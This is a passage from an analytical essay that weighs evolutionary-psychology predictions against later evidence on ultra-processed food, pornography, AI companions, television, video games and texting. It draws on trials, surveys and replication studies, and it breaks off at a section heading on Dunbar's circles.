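Two other differences stood out afterwards. People ate faster on the ultra-processed diet, and its solid food had about 85% more energy per gram. The researchers had matched the diets for this energy density overall, but only by dissolving fibre in the drinks served with the ultra-processed meals, and drinks do little to fill people up. Hall told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the team went back to the data to find which features of meals were linked to overeating, and thought energy density was probably the most important.

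Hall's group then designed a second trial to separate the possible causes. It compared four diets for a week each, varying energy density and the share of "hyperpalatable" foods, which Hall described to CSPI, an American consumer group, as foods high in, for example, both fat and sugar or both fat and salt. Hall (2024), in *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*, presented interim results from 18 of a planned 36 people:

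| Diet | Energy per gram of solid food | Energy from hyperpalatable foods | Daily intake compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-processed, high in both | 1.95 kcal | 74% | – |
| Ultra-processed, energy-dense only | 1.90 kcal | 56% | about 200 kcal less |
| Ultra-processed, low in both | 1.01 kcal | 55% | about 630 kcal less |
| Minimally processed, low in both | 0.99 kcal | 53% | about 170 kcal less |

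The total difference was about 1,000 kcal a day. The steps add up to that total only if the 630 kcal is the gap between the second and third diets, which would mean that energy density accounts for most of the effect. The steps for hyperpalatable food and for processing itself were not statistically significant. The nutritionist Marion Nestle (2024), in *Ultra-processed foods and calories*, instead took the 630 kcal to be the gap between the first and third diets.

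These results count against protein leverage as an explanation for why people overeat ultra-processed food, because all four diets contained 18% to 20% protein. Even if people ate to a fixed protein target, going from 19% to 18% protein would raise a 2,500 kcal intake by only about 140 kcal. Pleasantness and eating speed also did not differ significantly between the diets. The results could still change, since they cover only half of the planned participants.

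Other researchers did make a clear forecast about eating speed. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (Forde, Heuven and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of their preregistered prediction that people would eat less of an ultra-processed diet if its texture slowed them down. The trial gave 41 Dutch participants a slower and a faster version of the diet for two weeks each, matched for energy density and tastiness. As predicted, people ate less on the slower diet, but the difference of 369 kcal a day was nearly three times the 130 kcal the team had estimated when planning the trial. The slower diet also got less of its energy from fat (22%, against 33% or 34%), although the team's analysis suggests that this did not cause the difference.

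The gap was even larger in a Japanese trial that Nestle describes. People ate 813 kcal a day more on ultra-processed food, which the researchers attributed to less chewing. In a British trial, both diets followed official nutritional advice, and the 55 participants lost about 2% of their weight on minimally processed food and 1% on ultra-processed food over eight weeks, according to the review *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*. So someone who predicted that ultra-processed food always makes people gain weight would have been wrong.

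*What if we've got ultra-processed foods wrong?* (Ball, 2026) reports that researchers in Denmark, the Netherlands and the UK re-examined the existing trials and found at best weak evidence that processing itself causes weight gain. The ultra-processed foods were usually softer and higher in energy, and people may have eaten less of the alternatives because those foods were unfamiliar. Hall's participants rated the two diets equally familiar, which counts against the familiarity explanation, but the rest fits the interim results well.

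The main explanations differ in how far anyone had committed to them before the 2019 trial:

| Explanation | What researchers had said beforehand | How it has done since |
|---|---|---|
| Protein dilution | A dated hypothesis with a formula | At most half of the effect in 2019, and little of it in the second trial |
| Greater pleasure | A general claim, with no amount | No difference in pleasantness ratings |
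| Faster eating | Experiments had linked fast eating to larger meals | Passed a preregistered test in 2025, but did not differ in Hall's second trial |
| Energy density | Known to affect intake, and the 2019 team had tried to match it | The largest effect in the interim results |

The two explanations that have done best came from experiments on how people eat meals. An evolutionary theorist could easily add, after the fact, that ancestral food was bulky and took a lot of chewing.

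### Fat together with carbohydrate

Knowing that people like both fat and carbohydrate isn't enough to predict how much they will like the two together. Alexandra DiFeliceantonio and colleagues (2018) asked people to bid for snacks and found that they valued foods with both more highly than foods with the same calories mainly from fat or mainly from carbohydrate. Someone who assumed that each calorie of fat and each calorie of carbohydrate adds a fixed amount of reward would have predicted that people would value the combination between the other two.

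Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, note that researchers have since replicated the finding in the United States and Britain and found something similar in other mammals. They measure the mix of carbohydrate and fat with a "blend index", 1 − |2*x* − 1|, where *x* is carbohydrate's share of the energy from the two. The index is 1 for an even split and 0 for a food that has only one of them.

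Brunstrom and colleagues applied the index to the meals from Hall's 2019 trial. They predicted and found that people combined foods into meals more evenly balanced than the foods themselves. For unprocessed dinners, the index was about 0.41 for the separate foods and 0.72 for the meals. This is weaker support than it seems, because the kitchen had put fatty and starchy foods on the same plate, so eating a little of everything would also have produced a more balanced meal. It is more telling that people ate more calories in meals closer to an even split, and that ultra-processed lunches and dinners were closer to an even split than the unprocessed ones.

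The reanalysis also showed, unexpectedly, that people ate 57% more solid food by weight on the unprocessed diet. They still took in fewer calories because about half of that weight was food with less than 1 kcal per gram, mostly fruit and vegetables. Brunstrom and colleagues suggest that people were seeking vitamins and minerals as well as energy. That could be true, but they proposed it six years after the trial's main result became public, so it still needs a test on new data.

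The evolutionary explanation of the combination effect also came long after croissants and chocolate became popular. Peter Rogers and colleagues have argued that humans adapted to choose such foods because they supply more energy for the same feeling of fullness. The index does help with one old puzzle, since ice cream scores about 0.94 on the figures given earlier and an equal mixture of honey and animal fat only about 0.53. But adding more honey could raise the mixture's score to 1, so the index can't be the whole explanation.

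### Cues of scarcity

Another group of experiments tests whether people want richer food when they expect to run short. Under the insurance hypothesis, which Daniel Nettle and colleagues proposed in 2017, signs of scarcity lead people to eat more and store fat as a reserve. They offered it to explain the already known fact that obesity is more common among people with an insecure food supply. But the hypothesis also implies that merely seeing signs of scarcity should change what people like, which they had not tested.

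Folwarczny (2021), in *Anticipated Food Scarcity and Food Preferences*, tested whether expecting food scarcity changes food preferences by showing people a video about climate change causing food shortages in a distant place and time. These viewers preferred energy-dense over low-calorie foods more strongly than people who saw a different video. At least some of this work was preregistered, so it meets the requirement for a dated prediction. Because the comparison video might have caused the difference, Folwarczny ran five more studies that included a video of a walk through a winter forest. Some of these did not find a statistically significant effect, but Folwarczny judged that together they supported the earlier result.

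This is a real forecast about taste, and it seems to have been at least partly right. The evidence would be more convincing if independent researchers repeated the study, since its method resembles that of the mating-prime studies, which found no average effect in large replications. Folwarczny also measured preferences and left open whether people would choose different food. The forecast probably improves only a little on common sense, because most people would guess that a snowy forest makes stew more appealing than salad.

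*Old Minds, New Marketplaces* (2022), another chapter of Folwarczny's thesis, argues that food companies exploit preferences that suited our ancestors. Like Barrett's list of supernormal stimuli, it offers an explanation after the fact rather than a prediction.

### From category to product

Evolutionary reasoning predicts broad food preferences well. People like sweet and energy-dense food, probably even where their recent ancestors had little of it. But an observer with no theory would have predicted almost the same thing, so the correct prediction is only weak evidence for the theory.

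Evolutionary psychology has been better at predicting the direction of a change. Few people without a theory would have guessed that taking protein out of food makes people eat more of it, but in most of the comparisons they ate more. Its predictions of amounts have been poor. If people ate until they reached a fixed amount of protein, they would take in 50% more energy at 10% protein than at 15%, but the participants in Sydney took in 12% more. Successful predictions about which features make a recipe hard to stop eating, such as softness, energy density and a mixture of fat with carbohydrate, came mostly from feeding people and measuring what happened.

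The closest thing to a forecast about a particular kind of product concerns the "protein decoy", Raubenheimer and Simpson's term for a snack that tastes savoury, like meat, but contains little protein. People short of protein should be especially drawn to it. In the Sydney trial, people on the 10% diet favoured savoury-flavoured snacks over sweet ones, although the researchers had made both equally low in protein. But crisps had been on sale for generations by 2005, so the idea came too late to predict that people would want them, though it could help to predict when people would eat more of them.

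## The record on pornography and artificial companions

Forecasts about food mostly concern what everyone will like, but evolutionary accounts of pornography also predict who will like it, because they hold that selection shaped men's and women's desires differently. The fullest early account is *Sexual Choice*, a chapter of the anthropologist Donald Symons's 1979 book *The Evolution of Human Sexuality*. Symons argued that because a man could father a child with almost no time or energy, selection favoured men who became aroused at the sight of a fertile woman. Pregnancy took far more of a woman's time and energy, and if the sight of men had aroused her, she would have tended to mate at random. He concluded that men would be much keener than women on visual sexual material and on a succession of new partners, even in "artificial, modern environments".

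### The pattern was already on the newsstands

Symons already knew much about the outcome. Alfred Kinsey's surveys of American sexual behaviour had appeared around 1950, and a government commission had estimated in 1970 that the American pornography industry took in between $537 million and $574 million a year, almost entirely from men. So the claim that men like pornography more than women do was postdiction. The communication scholar Neil Malamuth was also explaining a known result when he argued in 1996 that pornography arouses men by appealing to preferences that evolved to solve ancestral mating problems (summarised in Pound's 2002 paper, *Male interest in visual cues of sperm competition risk*). Favaro's *Porn Trouble*, a critical account of the field, traces Malamuth's argument to the same difference in parental investment that Symons used.

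But Symons did take a risk about the future. Many sex researchers of the 1970s thought Kinsey's findings reflected the repression of women at the time, which implied that the difference would fade. Symons predicted that it would last. Later figures, set beside the ones Symons had, show that the answer depends heavily on the question:

| Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Had been aroused by pictures of nudes (Kinsey, 1953) | 54% | 12% |
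| Rated a magazine's nude photographs highly for interest (Boston students, 1976) | 88% | 46% |
| Use pornography, for example weekly (survey published in 2016) | 46% | 16% |
| Will view pornography at some point in their lives (recent estimate) | 94% | 87% |

The third row comes from *The Great Porn Experiment V2.0* (Sculley and Watkins, 2022) and the last from *Heterosexual men rate partners less favorably after pornography exposure* (Dolan, 2025). Men still use pornography far more often than women, and Peplau (2003) adds that they are more likely to spend money on it. Symons was right about that, but he also wrote that there was "no female market". If equal numbers of men and women answered the 2016 survey, women made up about a quarter of the regular users (16 ÷ 62). Women may have seemed uninterested in 1979 partly because pornography was harder for them to get. The editor of *Viva*,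 a women's magazine that dropped its male nudes in 1976, complained that the supermarkets and drugstores where women bought magazines often refused to stock it.

How much credit Symons deserves for his prediction depends on the forecast it is compared with. Suppose he gave a 95% chance that men would still be the main users decades later. Someone who had only looked at a newsstand might have said 90%, while a researcher who blamed repression might have said 50%. Symons would beat the first forecast by less than 0.1 bits and the second by about 0.9 bits.

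Symons also had to explain why, in experiments for the 1970 commission, between 60% and 85% of both men and women became aroused by erotic material. He replied that a woman who agrees to take part in such an experiment is in much the same position as one who has already agreed to sex, so her response is weak evidence of what she would seek out. Later figures on use support this distinction between what arouses women and what they seek out. But it also made his theory compatible with either laboratory result, whether women were aroused or not.

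### Advice to magazine editors

The same chapter contains three proper forecasts, offered as "unsolicited advice" to anyone who wanted to publish an erotic magazine for women:

- Photographs of men with erections would arouse women more than photographs of men without.
- Photographs of men together with women would work better than photographs of men alone.
- Pictures that told the story of a believable, developing relationship would work better than a series of different men.

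These predictions are specific and dated, and they concern a product that hardly existed at the time. Only the last already had direct support, because the women among the Boston students had said they would prefer such pictures.

Thirty-five years later, Spape, Timmers and colleagues (2014) tested the first in *Gender-specific genital and subjective sexual arousal to prepotent sexual features*. They measured the responses of heterosexual men and women to slideshows of aroused genitals, unaroused genitals and neutral pictures. Women responded most to pictures of erect penises, both by their own report and by physical measurement. Symons's advice was therefore sound, and it did better than the researchers' own hypothesis that women would respond to aroused genitals of either sex. However, the result fits less well with the theory behind the advice. Symons argued that selection had not favoured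 women who became aroused at the sight of male genitals, and that women respond to erotic pictures mainly by identifying with a woman in them, but these slideshows seem to have given women nobody to identify with.

### The appetite for novelty

In many species, a male that has lost sexual interest in one female regains it when a new one appears, which biologists call the Coolidge effect. Symons thought men's taste for variety worked in a similar way, and pornography can show them new women without limit.

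Experiments broadly support the sex difference. *Experimental Evidence for Sex Differences in Sexual Variety Preferences* reports two studies in which men showed a greater preference than women for variety in potential short-term partners. PsyPost's *Study on strategic ejaculation finds men produce better quality semen* (2015) describes an experiment in which men watched six films of the same woman and then a seventh of a different woman. During the seventh film, they ejaculated sooner and produced more semen and a greater number of moving sperm. They hadn't become slower over the first six films, so the change was not simply a recovery from boredom.

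Sculley and Watkins ran a stricter, preregistered test. They asked 123 heterosexual men to rate the faces and bodies of five women, then showed them a one-minute slideshow of actresses, either in pornographic pictures or fully clothed. The men then rated the same five women again, along with five new ones. Sculley and Watkins predicted that the pornographic slideshow would lower the ratings of the familiar women, but ratings of familiar bodies fell after either slideshow. Their other main prediction did better, since the men rated familiar women lower relative to new ones after the pornographic slideshow than after the clothed one.

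Gay men also rated familiar women lower the second time, regardless of what the slideshow contained. Some of the drop is therefore probably unrelated to sexual motivation, though without this comparison group it would have looked like a success for the theory.

### Predictions from sperm competition

Nicholas Pound made the more surprising prediction that pornography showing one woman with several men should appeal to men more than comparable material without signs of a rival. If a woman has sex with two men within a few days, their sperm may compete to fertilise the same egg. In species where this happens often, males father more offspring if they respond to the danger by mating promptly and frequently. Pound reasoned that men may therefore find signs of a rival arousing, although they generally hate the idea of sharing a partner.

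Few people would have guessed this from common sense, and other evolutionary reasoning leads to the opposite prediction. If men want a variety of partners, as Symons argued, they should prefer scenes of one man with several women. A theorist could therefore have derived either prediction from natural selection, as in the car park study of heights.

Pound counted images on websites and scenes in commercial videos, and found that several men with one woman was the more common arrangement. The websites and videos were public before anyone counted them, so these counts are a weaker test than they appear. Pound also gave men an online questionnaire and unobtrusively recorded which images visitors to a site chose to view. The same arrangement was more popular in both.

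A different study found that men say they prefer to watch one man with two women. In *Human sperm competition in postindustrial ecologies*, McKibbin, Pham and Shackelford (2013) tried to settle the conflict with sales figures. They took a random sample of 166 DVDs from a catalogue of 49,493 and counted the pictures of several men with one woman, and of several women with one man, on the covers and in the sample screenshots. Only the number with several men predicted how well a DVD sold. In *Pornography, sperm competition, and behavioural ecology*, the same researchers conclude that what men say they watch may differ from what they actually watch.

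That may be so, but Pound's questionnaire also relied on what men said, and its results were counted as support for the theory. If self-reports are unreliable, both sets of results should be discarded. The DVD figures show only a correlation, and films with many men on the cover may also differ in price, length or publicity. Research that Sculley and Watkins cite found that, among people who use pornography, women lean particularly towards scenes with more than two people, while men lean towards amateur material. Neither sperm competition theory nor Symons's advice to editors predicts either preference, although women who use pornography may differ from those who don't.

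The theory also predicts that men will produce better semen when they see signs of a rival. In *Image content influences men's semen quality*, Kilgallon and Simmons (2005) report that men who looked at images of sperm competition had a higher percentage of moving sperm. According to Protein's *Darwin*, the 52 volunteers saw either two men with a woman or only women. The second kind of picture showed no men at all, so the two kinds differed in more than the presence of a rival. The effect also emerged after adjustments for lifestyle, including where the men kept their mobile phones, and analyses with many such adjustments can find an effect by chance.

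Later work has not settled the matter:

- In one experiment, 45 men each gave a sample after imagining their partner's infidelity and another after a neutral exercise. The quality of the semen, which the researchers assessed on 17 clinical measures, was no better after the thought of infidelity.
- ScienceAlert describes a study of 34 couples in which men whose partners had more male friends and colleagues produced more concentrated sperm.
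- PsyPost's *Scientists investigating human sperm competition stumble upon an intriguing paradox* reports that men who thought their partners more faithful had a higher concentration of fast-moving sperm, which is roughly the reverse of what the theory implies.

There are so many possible measures of semen and of rivalry that some will agree with the theory by chance. The evidence is stronger for the prediction about what men choose to watch than for the one about semen, but neither has had a large preregistered test. Other evolutionary predictions about content have had similarly mixed results. Paul and Kobach (2014, *Male-Female Reactions to Variations in Sexual Explicitness in Pornography*) found that showing a man's climax made milder material more arousing to men but made no difference in more explicit material.

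### Erotica and love for a partner

If pornography is a supernormal stimulus, ordinary partners might seem less attractive by comparison. The social psychologists Douglas Kenrick, Sara Gutierres and Laurie Goldberg tested this in 1989. According to Sex and Psychology's *Are Men Less In Love With Their Wives After Reading Playboy?*, half of the participants looked at 16 nude centrefolds of the opposite sex and the other half looked at abstract art. All then rated how attracted they were to their partners and how much they loved them. Men who had seen the centrefolds reported less attraction and love, but women's ratings did not change. This fitted the evolutionary view that men weigh a partner's looks more heavily than women do, and politicians and journalists have cited the study ever since as proof that pornography harms relationships.

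The key finding rested on just 63 men, according to IFLScience's *Perhaps porn doesn't make men fall out of love after all*, and nobody published a replication for 27 years. Rhonda Balzarini and colleagues then ran three, with about ten times as many participants and with Kenrick's advice on the materials. They found no effect in men or women. In an interview for Dolan's (2017) *Exposure to pornography doesn't reduce attraction and love for romantic partners*, Balzarini suggested that the original effect may have been tiny or absent. Another possibility is that nude pictures are now so common that a few more make no difference. If so, a forecaster would have to know how much of the new stimulus people had already seen, which can't be inferred from ancestral history.

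Dolan's 2025 article describes an experiment that did find a contrast effect. The psychologist Alicia McLean had 144 people in relationships watch half an hour of a pornographic film, an action film or a cartoon, all about pirates. Heterosexual men who saw the pornographic film rated their partners as less attractive than heterosexual men who saw the other films did. But the three larger replications deserve more weight, because only about a third of McLean's participants were men. That is roughly 48 men, or an average of 16 per film even if all of them were heterosexual.

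### What people turned out to search for

None of these accounts said much about the range of what people watch. The neuroscientists Ogi Ogas and Sai Gaddam analysed about 400 million web searches for *A Billion Wicked Thoughts* (2011), and around one in eight was sexual. The sexual searches covered a great many categories, some of them very specialised, and several popular ones would have surprised Symons. For example, he expected women's attractiveness to men to decline with age, but searches for older women were among the most common.

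Animation was another popular category. Symons might have partly anticipated this, since the chapter mentions sexual carvings and charcoal drawings from India and New Guinea, and Kinsey's question about nudes had covered drawings as well as photographs. Tinbergen's sticklebacks attacked crude models, so it is also unsurprising that a drawing can arouse people. But it is much harder to explain why anyone would choose a drawing when films of real people are free and unlimited. One could say that artists can exaggerate the right features, as with the giant blue eggs, but one could just as easily have used evolution to predict that people would abandon drawings once they had films.

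The search data are a poor test of sex differences because the logs don't identify who typed each query, and Ogas and Gaddam often had to infer whether it was a man or a woman. They also drew up the categories themselves, and people tend to search with labels they have learned from websites. Fan fiction writers, whom Ogas and Gaddam had tried to survey in 2009, complained of leading questions and poor ethical safeguards. These problems affect the ranking of the categories more than their variety, which anyone can see in the menu of a large pornography site.

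### Artificial friends and lovers

Pornography existed long before anyone explained it in evolutionary terms. Artificial companions are a more useful test because the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks wrote about them before most people had encountered one. In *Artificial Intimacy* (2021), he argued that machines would increasingly engage the capacities people use to make friends, gossip and fall in love. Brooks thought that more familiar kinds of software, which learn from their users, were already entering people's relationships, although humanoid sex robots got most of the attention at the time.

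Brooks has predicted well at that coarse level. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and companions with only text and a voice have spread much further than robots. *Counterfeit Connections* (2025), a survey of about 3,000 American adults by Brian Willoughby and colleagues at Brigham Young University, found that 19% said they had chatted with an AI system that simulated a romantic partner. Common Sense Media, an American charity, found in the same year that 72% of American teenagers had tried some kind of AI companion.

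An observer without evolutionary theory could have said much the same in 2021, though. Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend, had been available since 2017. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was dismayed to see people confide in ELIZA, a program that did little more than turn their sentences into questions. The theory therefore deserves credit only if it can predict finer details, such as who uses companions and what for.

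Among adults under 30 in the Willoughby survey, 31% of men and 23% of women had tried a romantic chatbot. The rate is again higher for men, but only by 1.3 to 1, compared with 2.9 to 1 for regular use of pornography. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the first counts anyone who has ever tried a chatbot and the second counts only habitual users of pornography. Symons's reasoning could explain the smaller gap, since a chatbot can offer the developing relationship that he advised editors to offer women. But this explanation comes after the figures, and the same reasoning could also have explained a gap as wide as the one for pornography, since a chatbot can offer men endless new partners.

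The teenagers in the Common Sense survey most often gave entertainment and curiosity as their reasons for using companions, and about a third had used them for social interaction or relationships. Intimacy is also a small part of how people use general assistants. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), classed 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% as games and role play. These figures exclude apps built for companionship, where the shares must be far higher, and ChatGPT receives so many messages that even a small share represents a lot of conversations.

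Some attachments also began by accident. Researchers at MIT analysed about 1,500 popular posts from an online forum for people with AI partners. More of the posters described a relationship that had grown out of ordinary use, such as help with work, than described looking for a companion. Brooks's general account fits this finding, because the capacity to bond with whoever listens and answers doesn't depend on what the product is for. A forecast of this pattern would have been impressive if someone had made it in 2021.

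Researchers could still make several more specific forecasts. For example, Symons's argument implies that men will outnumber women by much more among users of companions that send sexual images than among users of companions that only talk, and that men will switch between characters more often than women do. The companies that run these services could check both forecasts against their records.

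## The record on video games and social media

In 2002 the sociologist Satoshi Kanazawa proposed that the mind treats television characters as friends, and he used survey data to test the idea. His claim was bolder than a similar one about artificial companions, because television characters can't answer the people watching them.

### Friends on television

In *Bowling with our imaginary friends*, Kanazawa (2002) predicted that people who watch more television would feel as if they had more friends, because any face our ancestors saw repeatedly belonged to a friend or relative. He drew an analogy with pornography. Photographs of naked women arouse men who can't have sex with the women in them, presumably because in the ancestral environment any naked woman a man saw was real. Kanazawa also predicted that programmes about families would have this effect on women and programmes about people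 at work would have it on men, because women's close friends are more often relatives and men's are more often colleagues.

The political scientist Robert Putnam blamed television for Americans' withdrawal from clubs and civic life. Kanazawa took this to imply that heavy viewers would be less satisfied with their friendships.

The data came from the General Social Survey, which interviews a representative sample of American adults. In 1993 it asked people how satisfied they were with their friendships, on a seven-point scale, and how often they watched various kinds of programme, on a five-point scale from never to every day. Kanazawa analysed about 610 women and 430 men. The first three rows below give the change in satisfaction for each step up in viewing, after allowing for age, race, education, marriage and total viewing time:

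| Viewing | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Dramas and sitcoms | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| News | +0.05 | +0.14 |
| Public television (PBS) | −0.04 | +0.16 |
| Each extra hour a day of any television | −0.02 to 0.00 | −0.13 to −0.11 |

Women who watched more dramas and sitcoms, many of them about families, were significantly more satisfied. Men who watched more public television, which Kanazawa thought showed more people at work, were also significantly more satisfied. The result for men who watched more news narrowly missed significance. So the finer prediction seems to have been quite accurate.

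The broad prediction did badly. Women's satisfaction did not vary with total viewing time, and men who watched more were clearly less satisfied, by about half a point for every four extra hours a day. Kanazawa used viewing time only as a control and concluded that the data contradicted Putnam, but the data for men fit Putnam better.

Some of the effects are also implausibly large. In the 1986 survey, each additional friend was associated with 0.018 points more satisfaction among men. Watching public television several times a week instead of several times a month was associated with as much extra satisfaction as having about nine more friends (0.163 ÷ 0.0179). More likely, men who choose public television differ from other men in ways the survey didn't measure. The more specific prediction is about a difference between the sexes, but that difference is convincing only for public television,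 where it is about three times its standard error. It is 1.6 times its standard error for dramas and sitcoms, and about equal to it for news.

In *The relativity of relative satisfaction*, Kanazawa (2003) answers a further objection from the sociologist Jeremy Freese, that people who are satisfied with one part of their lives tend to be satisfied with the rest. Freese reanalysed the data and found that television had no effect on satisfaction with friendships relative to satisfaction with life in general. Kanazawa replied by adding a different control, whether people said they were very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. The results for women and sitcoms and for men and public television survived, but the one for men and news weakened further. Kanazawa concluded, fairly, that the answer depends on how one measures general satisfaction, but that is also a reason not to rely on the finding.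 A question with three possible answers is a crude control, and it probably leaves much of the difference between contented and discontented people in the data.

It's also hard to say how much of a forecast this was. The survey answers were nine years old when Kanazawa published, and the only evidence that he made the prediction before analyzing them is his own statement in the paper. And he predicted an effect of watching television rather than people's desire to watch it, which was already well known by 2002.

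His wider idea has better support. University at Buffalo's *A Warm TV Can Drive Away Feelings of Loneliness and Rejection* (2009) describes four studies in which favourite programmes gave people a feeling of belonging, even after friends or family had rejected them. But people could get this comfort even if they can tell characters from friends, just as a letter from someone far away can comfort a reader who knows they are alone.

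### Plots and invented worlds

Evolutionary psychologists have also tried to explain which stories people like. The marketing scholar Gad Saad calls song lyrics and film plots "fossils of the human mind", because they reveal preferences that people everywhere share. He links much of what people consume to survival, mating, helping relatives or exchanging favours. It is hard to think of a popular film that involves none of these, so the scheme is little help in predicting which films will be popular. Saad also starts from stories that have already succeeded and infers the preferences behind them.

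In *Exploratory preferences explain the human fascination for imaginary worlds in fictional stories* (2023), Edgar Dubourg, Nicolas Baumard and colleagues proposed that invented worlds such as those of *Star Wars* and *Harry Potter* appeal to a curiosity that evolved for exploring real places. They predicted that such stories would appeal most to the people keenest to explore, whom they expected to be the young, men, people in richer places and people who score high on openness to experience, a standard personality trait. The results of a preregistered experiment with 230 people and an analysis of large film databases broadly matched these predictions.

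This is a respectable result, though anyone familiar with science fiction audiences could have guessed the link with young men. The link with wealth is less obvious and so more impressive. But again the prediction concerns who likes an existing kind of story. Nobody used the theory in 1950 to predict that invented worlds would come to dominate popular fiction.

### Two genres out of many

The fullest evolutionary accounts of video games appeared around 2010, when games were already a large industry. Mendenhall, Saad and Nepomuceno's chapter in *Evolutionary Psychology and Information Systems Research* (2010) sought evolutionary explanations for the content of games, including players' preferences among characters and landscapes, the goals that games set, and the differences between men's and women's gaming. A companion chapter, *Exploring Video Games from an Evolutionary Psychological Perspective*,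 notes that American game sales reached $9.5 billion in 2007, about the same as cinema takings.

The companion chapter covers only two genres. In online role-playing games, players earn points by killing monsters and completing quests, and each level takes longer to reach than the last. In first-person shooters, players shoot at enemies from their character's point of view. Both genres suit an evolutionary explanation, since our ancestors also competed for status and fought. The chapter also defines a "Savanna Principle", which holds that hypotheses about human behaviour that ignore our evolutionary past in Africa will eventually prove false. This is a prediction about theories, and it does not help predict which game will become popular next.

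Meanwhile, the fastest-spreading game was *FarmVille*, which Zynga launched on Facebook in 2009. It had no monsters or guns, and players planted crops and came back later to harvest them. By early 2010 it had more than 80 million players a month. *World of Warcraft*, the leading online role-playing game, peaked at about 12 million subscribers that year. The comparison favors *FarmVille* because it was free.

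Later figures show how much of gaming lies outside the two genres. In 2017 the research company Quantic Foundry published the share of women among the players of each kind of game, from a survey of more than 270,000 people:

| Kind of game | Share of players who were women |
|---|---|
| Matching puzzles, such as *Candy Crush* | 69% |
| Family and farming simulations | 69% |
| Fantasy online role-playing | 36% |
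| First-person shooters | 7% |
| Sports | 2% |

The respondents chose to take part, and men far outnumbered women among them, so the exact percentages may be off. But the gap for shooters is too wide to be an accident. Evolutionary psychologists can explain it: *The effect of a physically formidable competitor or cooperator* presents a model in which such games should appeal most to men, because men faced stronger evolutionary pressure to compete physically. However, the industry already knew that men bought more violent games than women did.

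Another evolutionary account suggests that violent games let people of both sexes practise dominance, which once helped in winning mates. Researchers proposed it in The Conversation's *Video gamers are sexy or at least they think they are*, after finding that the players most interested in sex tended to play the most violent games. Evolutionary theories have therefore been used to explain both why women avoid violent games and why some women play them. Social explanations fit some of the evidence at least as well. Melzer (2019), in *Of princesses, paladins, and player motivations*, finds that the usual roles of male and female characters fit both evolutionary accounts and accounts based on gender roles.

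Quantic Foundry also asked people why they play. Men most often gave competition or destruction as their main motive, which the theory can easily accommodate. Women most often gave completion (finishing every task and collecting every item) or fantasy. Completion doesn't correspond to any well-known problem that our ancestors faced.

### Blocks, crops and dirty patios

Someone reasoning from the ancestral environment might not have predicted that puzzle, farming and cleaning games would be popular. In *Tetris*, a hit since the 1980s, players fit falling blocks together. Millions of people have played *PowerWash Simulator*, in which they hose dirt off patios and vans. *Minecraft*, where players dig up and stack crude cubes, has sold more than 300 million copies, more than any other game.

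Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, so a forecaster who thinks of our ancestors as hunter-gatherers would probably have predicted that hunting games would be popular, but they are a niche. A theorist who already knows about *FarmVille* can say that it appeals to an old interest in ripening plants, and that washing a virtual patio satisfies a disgust that protected us from disease. Another chapter in the 2010 volume is titled "The Modern Hunter-Gatherer Hunts Aliens and Gathers Power-Ups". If picking up a glowing mushroom counts as gathering, most games contain some gathering, and the theory no longer distinguishes the hits from the failures.

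*Minecraft*, the best-selling video game, had graphics that looked old-fashioned when it came out. This also fits poorly with the prediction that games would become supernormal stimuli, which would have led a forecaster to expect exaggerated versions of ancestral cues, such as more realistic fights or more beautiful characters. Studios did make such games and sold many copies.

Easterly, Carnegie and Harper did publish a prediction about games before collecting the data, in *Evolution and Digital Game Studies* (2009). They built on work by Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett on the "hot hand", the expectation that a run of successes will continue. Psychologists had treated this as a mistake, because each coin toss or slot machine spin is independent of the last. Wilke and Barrett argued that it made sense for foragers, since a person who finds one berry is likely to find more nearby. They tested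 this with a simple computer game in which players guessed 100 times whether the next picture would be a hit or a miss. Both students in Los Angeles and Shuar hunter-horticulturalists in Ecuador expected streaks by default, even for birds' nests and bus stops, which don't tend to cluster as berries and parking spaces do, though players could learn to stop expecting streaks.

Easterly and colleagues planned to repeat the game in Argentina, Japan, India and the United States with four kinds of image: photographs, three-dimensional models, simple drawings and plain text. They predicted that all four would produce similar streaks of guesses. This is a forecast about how players judge chances, and predicting which games they enjoy would require a further theory. It was also already well known that people believe in lucky streaks.

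People may have evolved to enjoy playing games together because it creates friendships. *What computer simulations reveal about the evolutionary purpose of gaming* (Dolan, 2026) describes a recent test of this idea. Playing games didn't immediately produce new friendships in the laboratory, so the experiment gave the idea no clear support. The researchers also ran computer simulations, in which the benefits of play depended on the players' skill and the dangers around them. These suggest that gaming could have evolved for social reasons. Because a laboratory is a safe place, the theory may still be right, but only in a form that is harder to test.

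### Media naturalness and the text message

Around the time of Kanazawa's paper, the information systems researcher Ned Kock predicted that people would find an electronic communication medium more adequate, and easier to use, the more features of face-to-face conversation it kept, such as seeing and hearing the other person and getting an immediate reply. He reasoned that our ancestors communicated face to face, so we should have inherited a bias towards doing the same.

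From this, Kock hypothesized in *Evolution and Media Naturalness* that, other things being equal, a less natural medium should demand more mental effort, cause more ambiguity and leave people less physiologically aroused. A video call should therefore be easier than a phone call, and a phone call easier than texting.

The theory did poorly at predicting what people would choose. In 2012 the British regulator Ofcom reported that 58% of adults sent text messages every day, while 49% met friends or family face to face every day. People texted even though their phones could also make calls. Big Think describes young people's romantic habits as running against the theory too, although courtship is where one might most expect people to want to see and hear each other.

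Kock's defenders can reasonably reply that the theory is about how much effort communication takes, not how popular a medium becomes. A text message is cheap and private, and the other person can answer it later. In return, people may accept some extra effort and ambiguity, such as the risk of misreading a message's tone. Kock also said that naturalness would matter most for tasks that need intense communication, and few people choose to negotiate a divorce settlement by text. The spread of emojis and voice notes, which restore some of the missing expression, also fits the theory.

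This defence leaves the theory with little power to predict. *The Psychobiological Model*, a later version of the theory, adds that other factors counterbalance the effect of naturalness, including people's ability to adapt to a medium. The theory can then explain trouble with text by the medium's unnaturalness, and success with text by adaptation. It can still make a fair prediction about the first few times a person uses a new tool for a difficult task. But to predict that texting would become so common, someone would have had to weigh a little extra effort against convenience, and evolutionary history doesn't show how much weight people give to each.

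### Dunbar's circles

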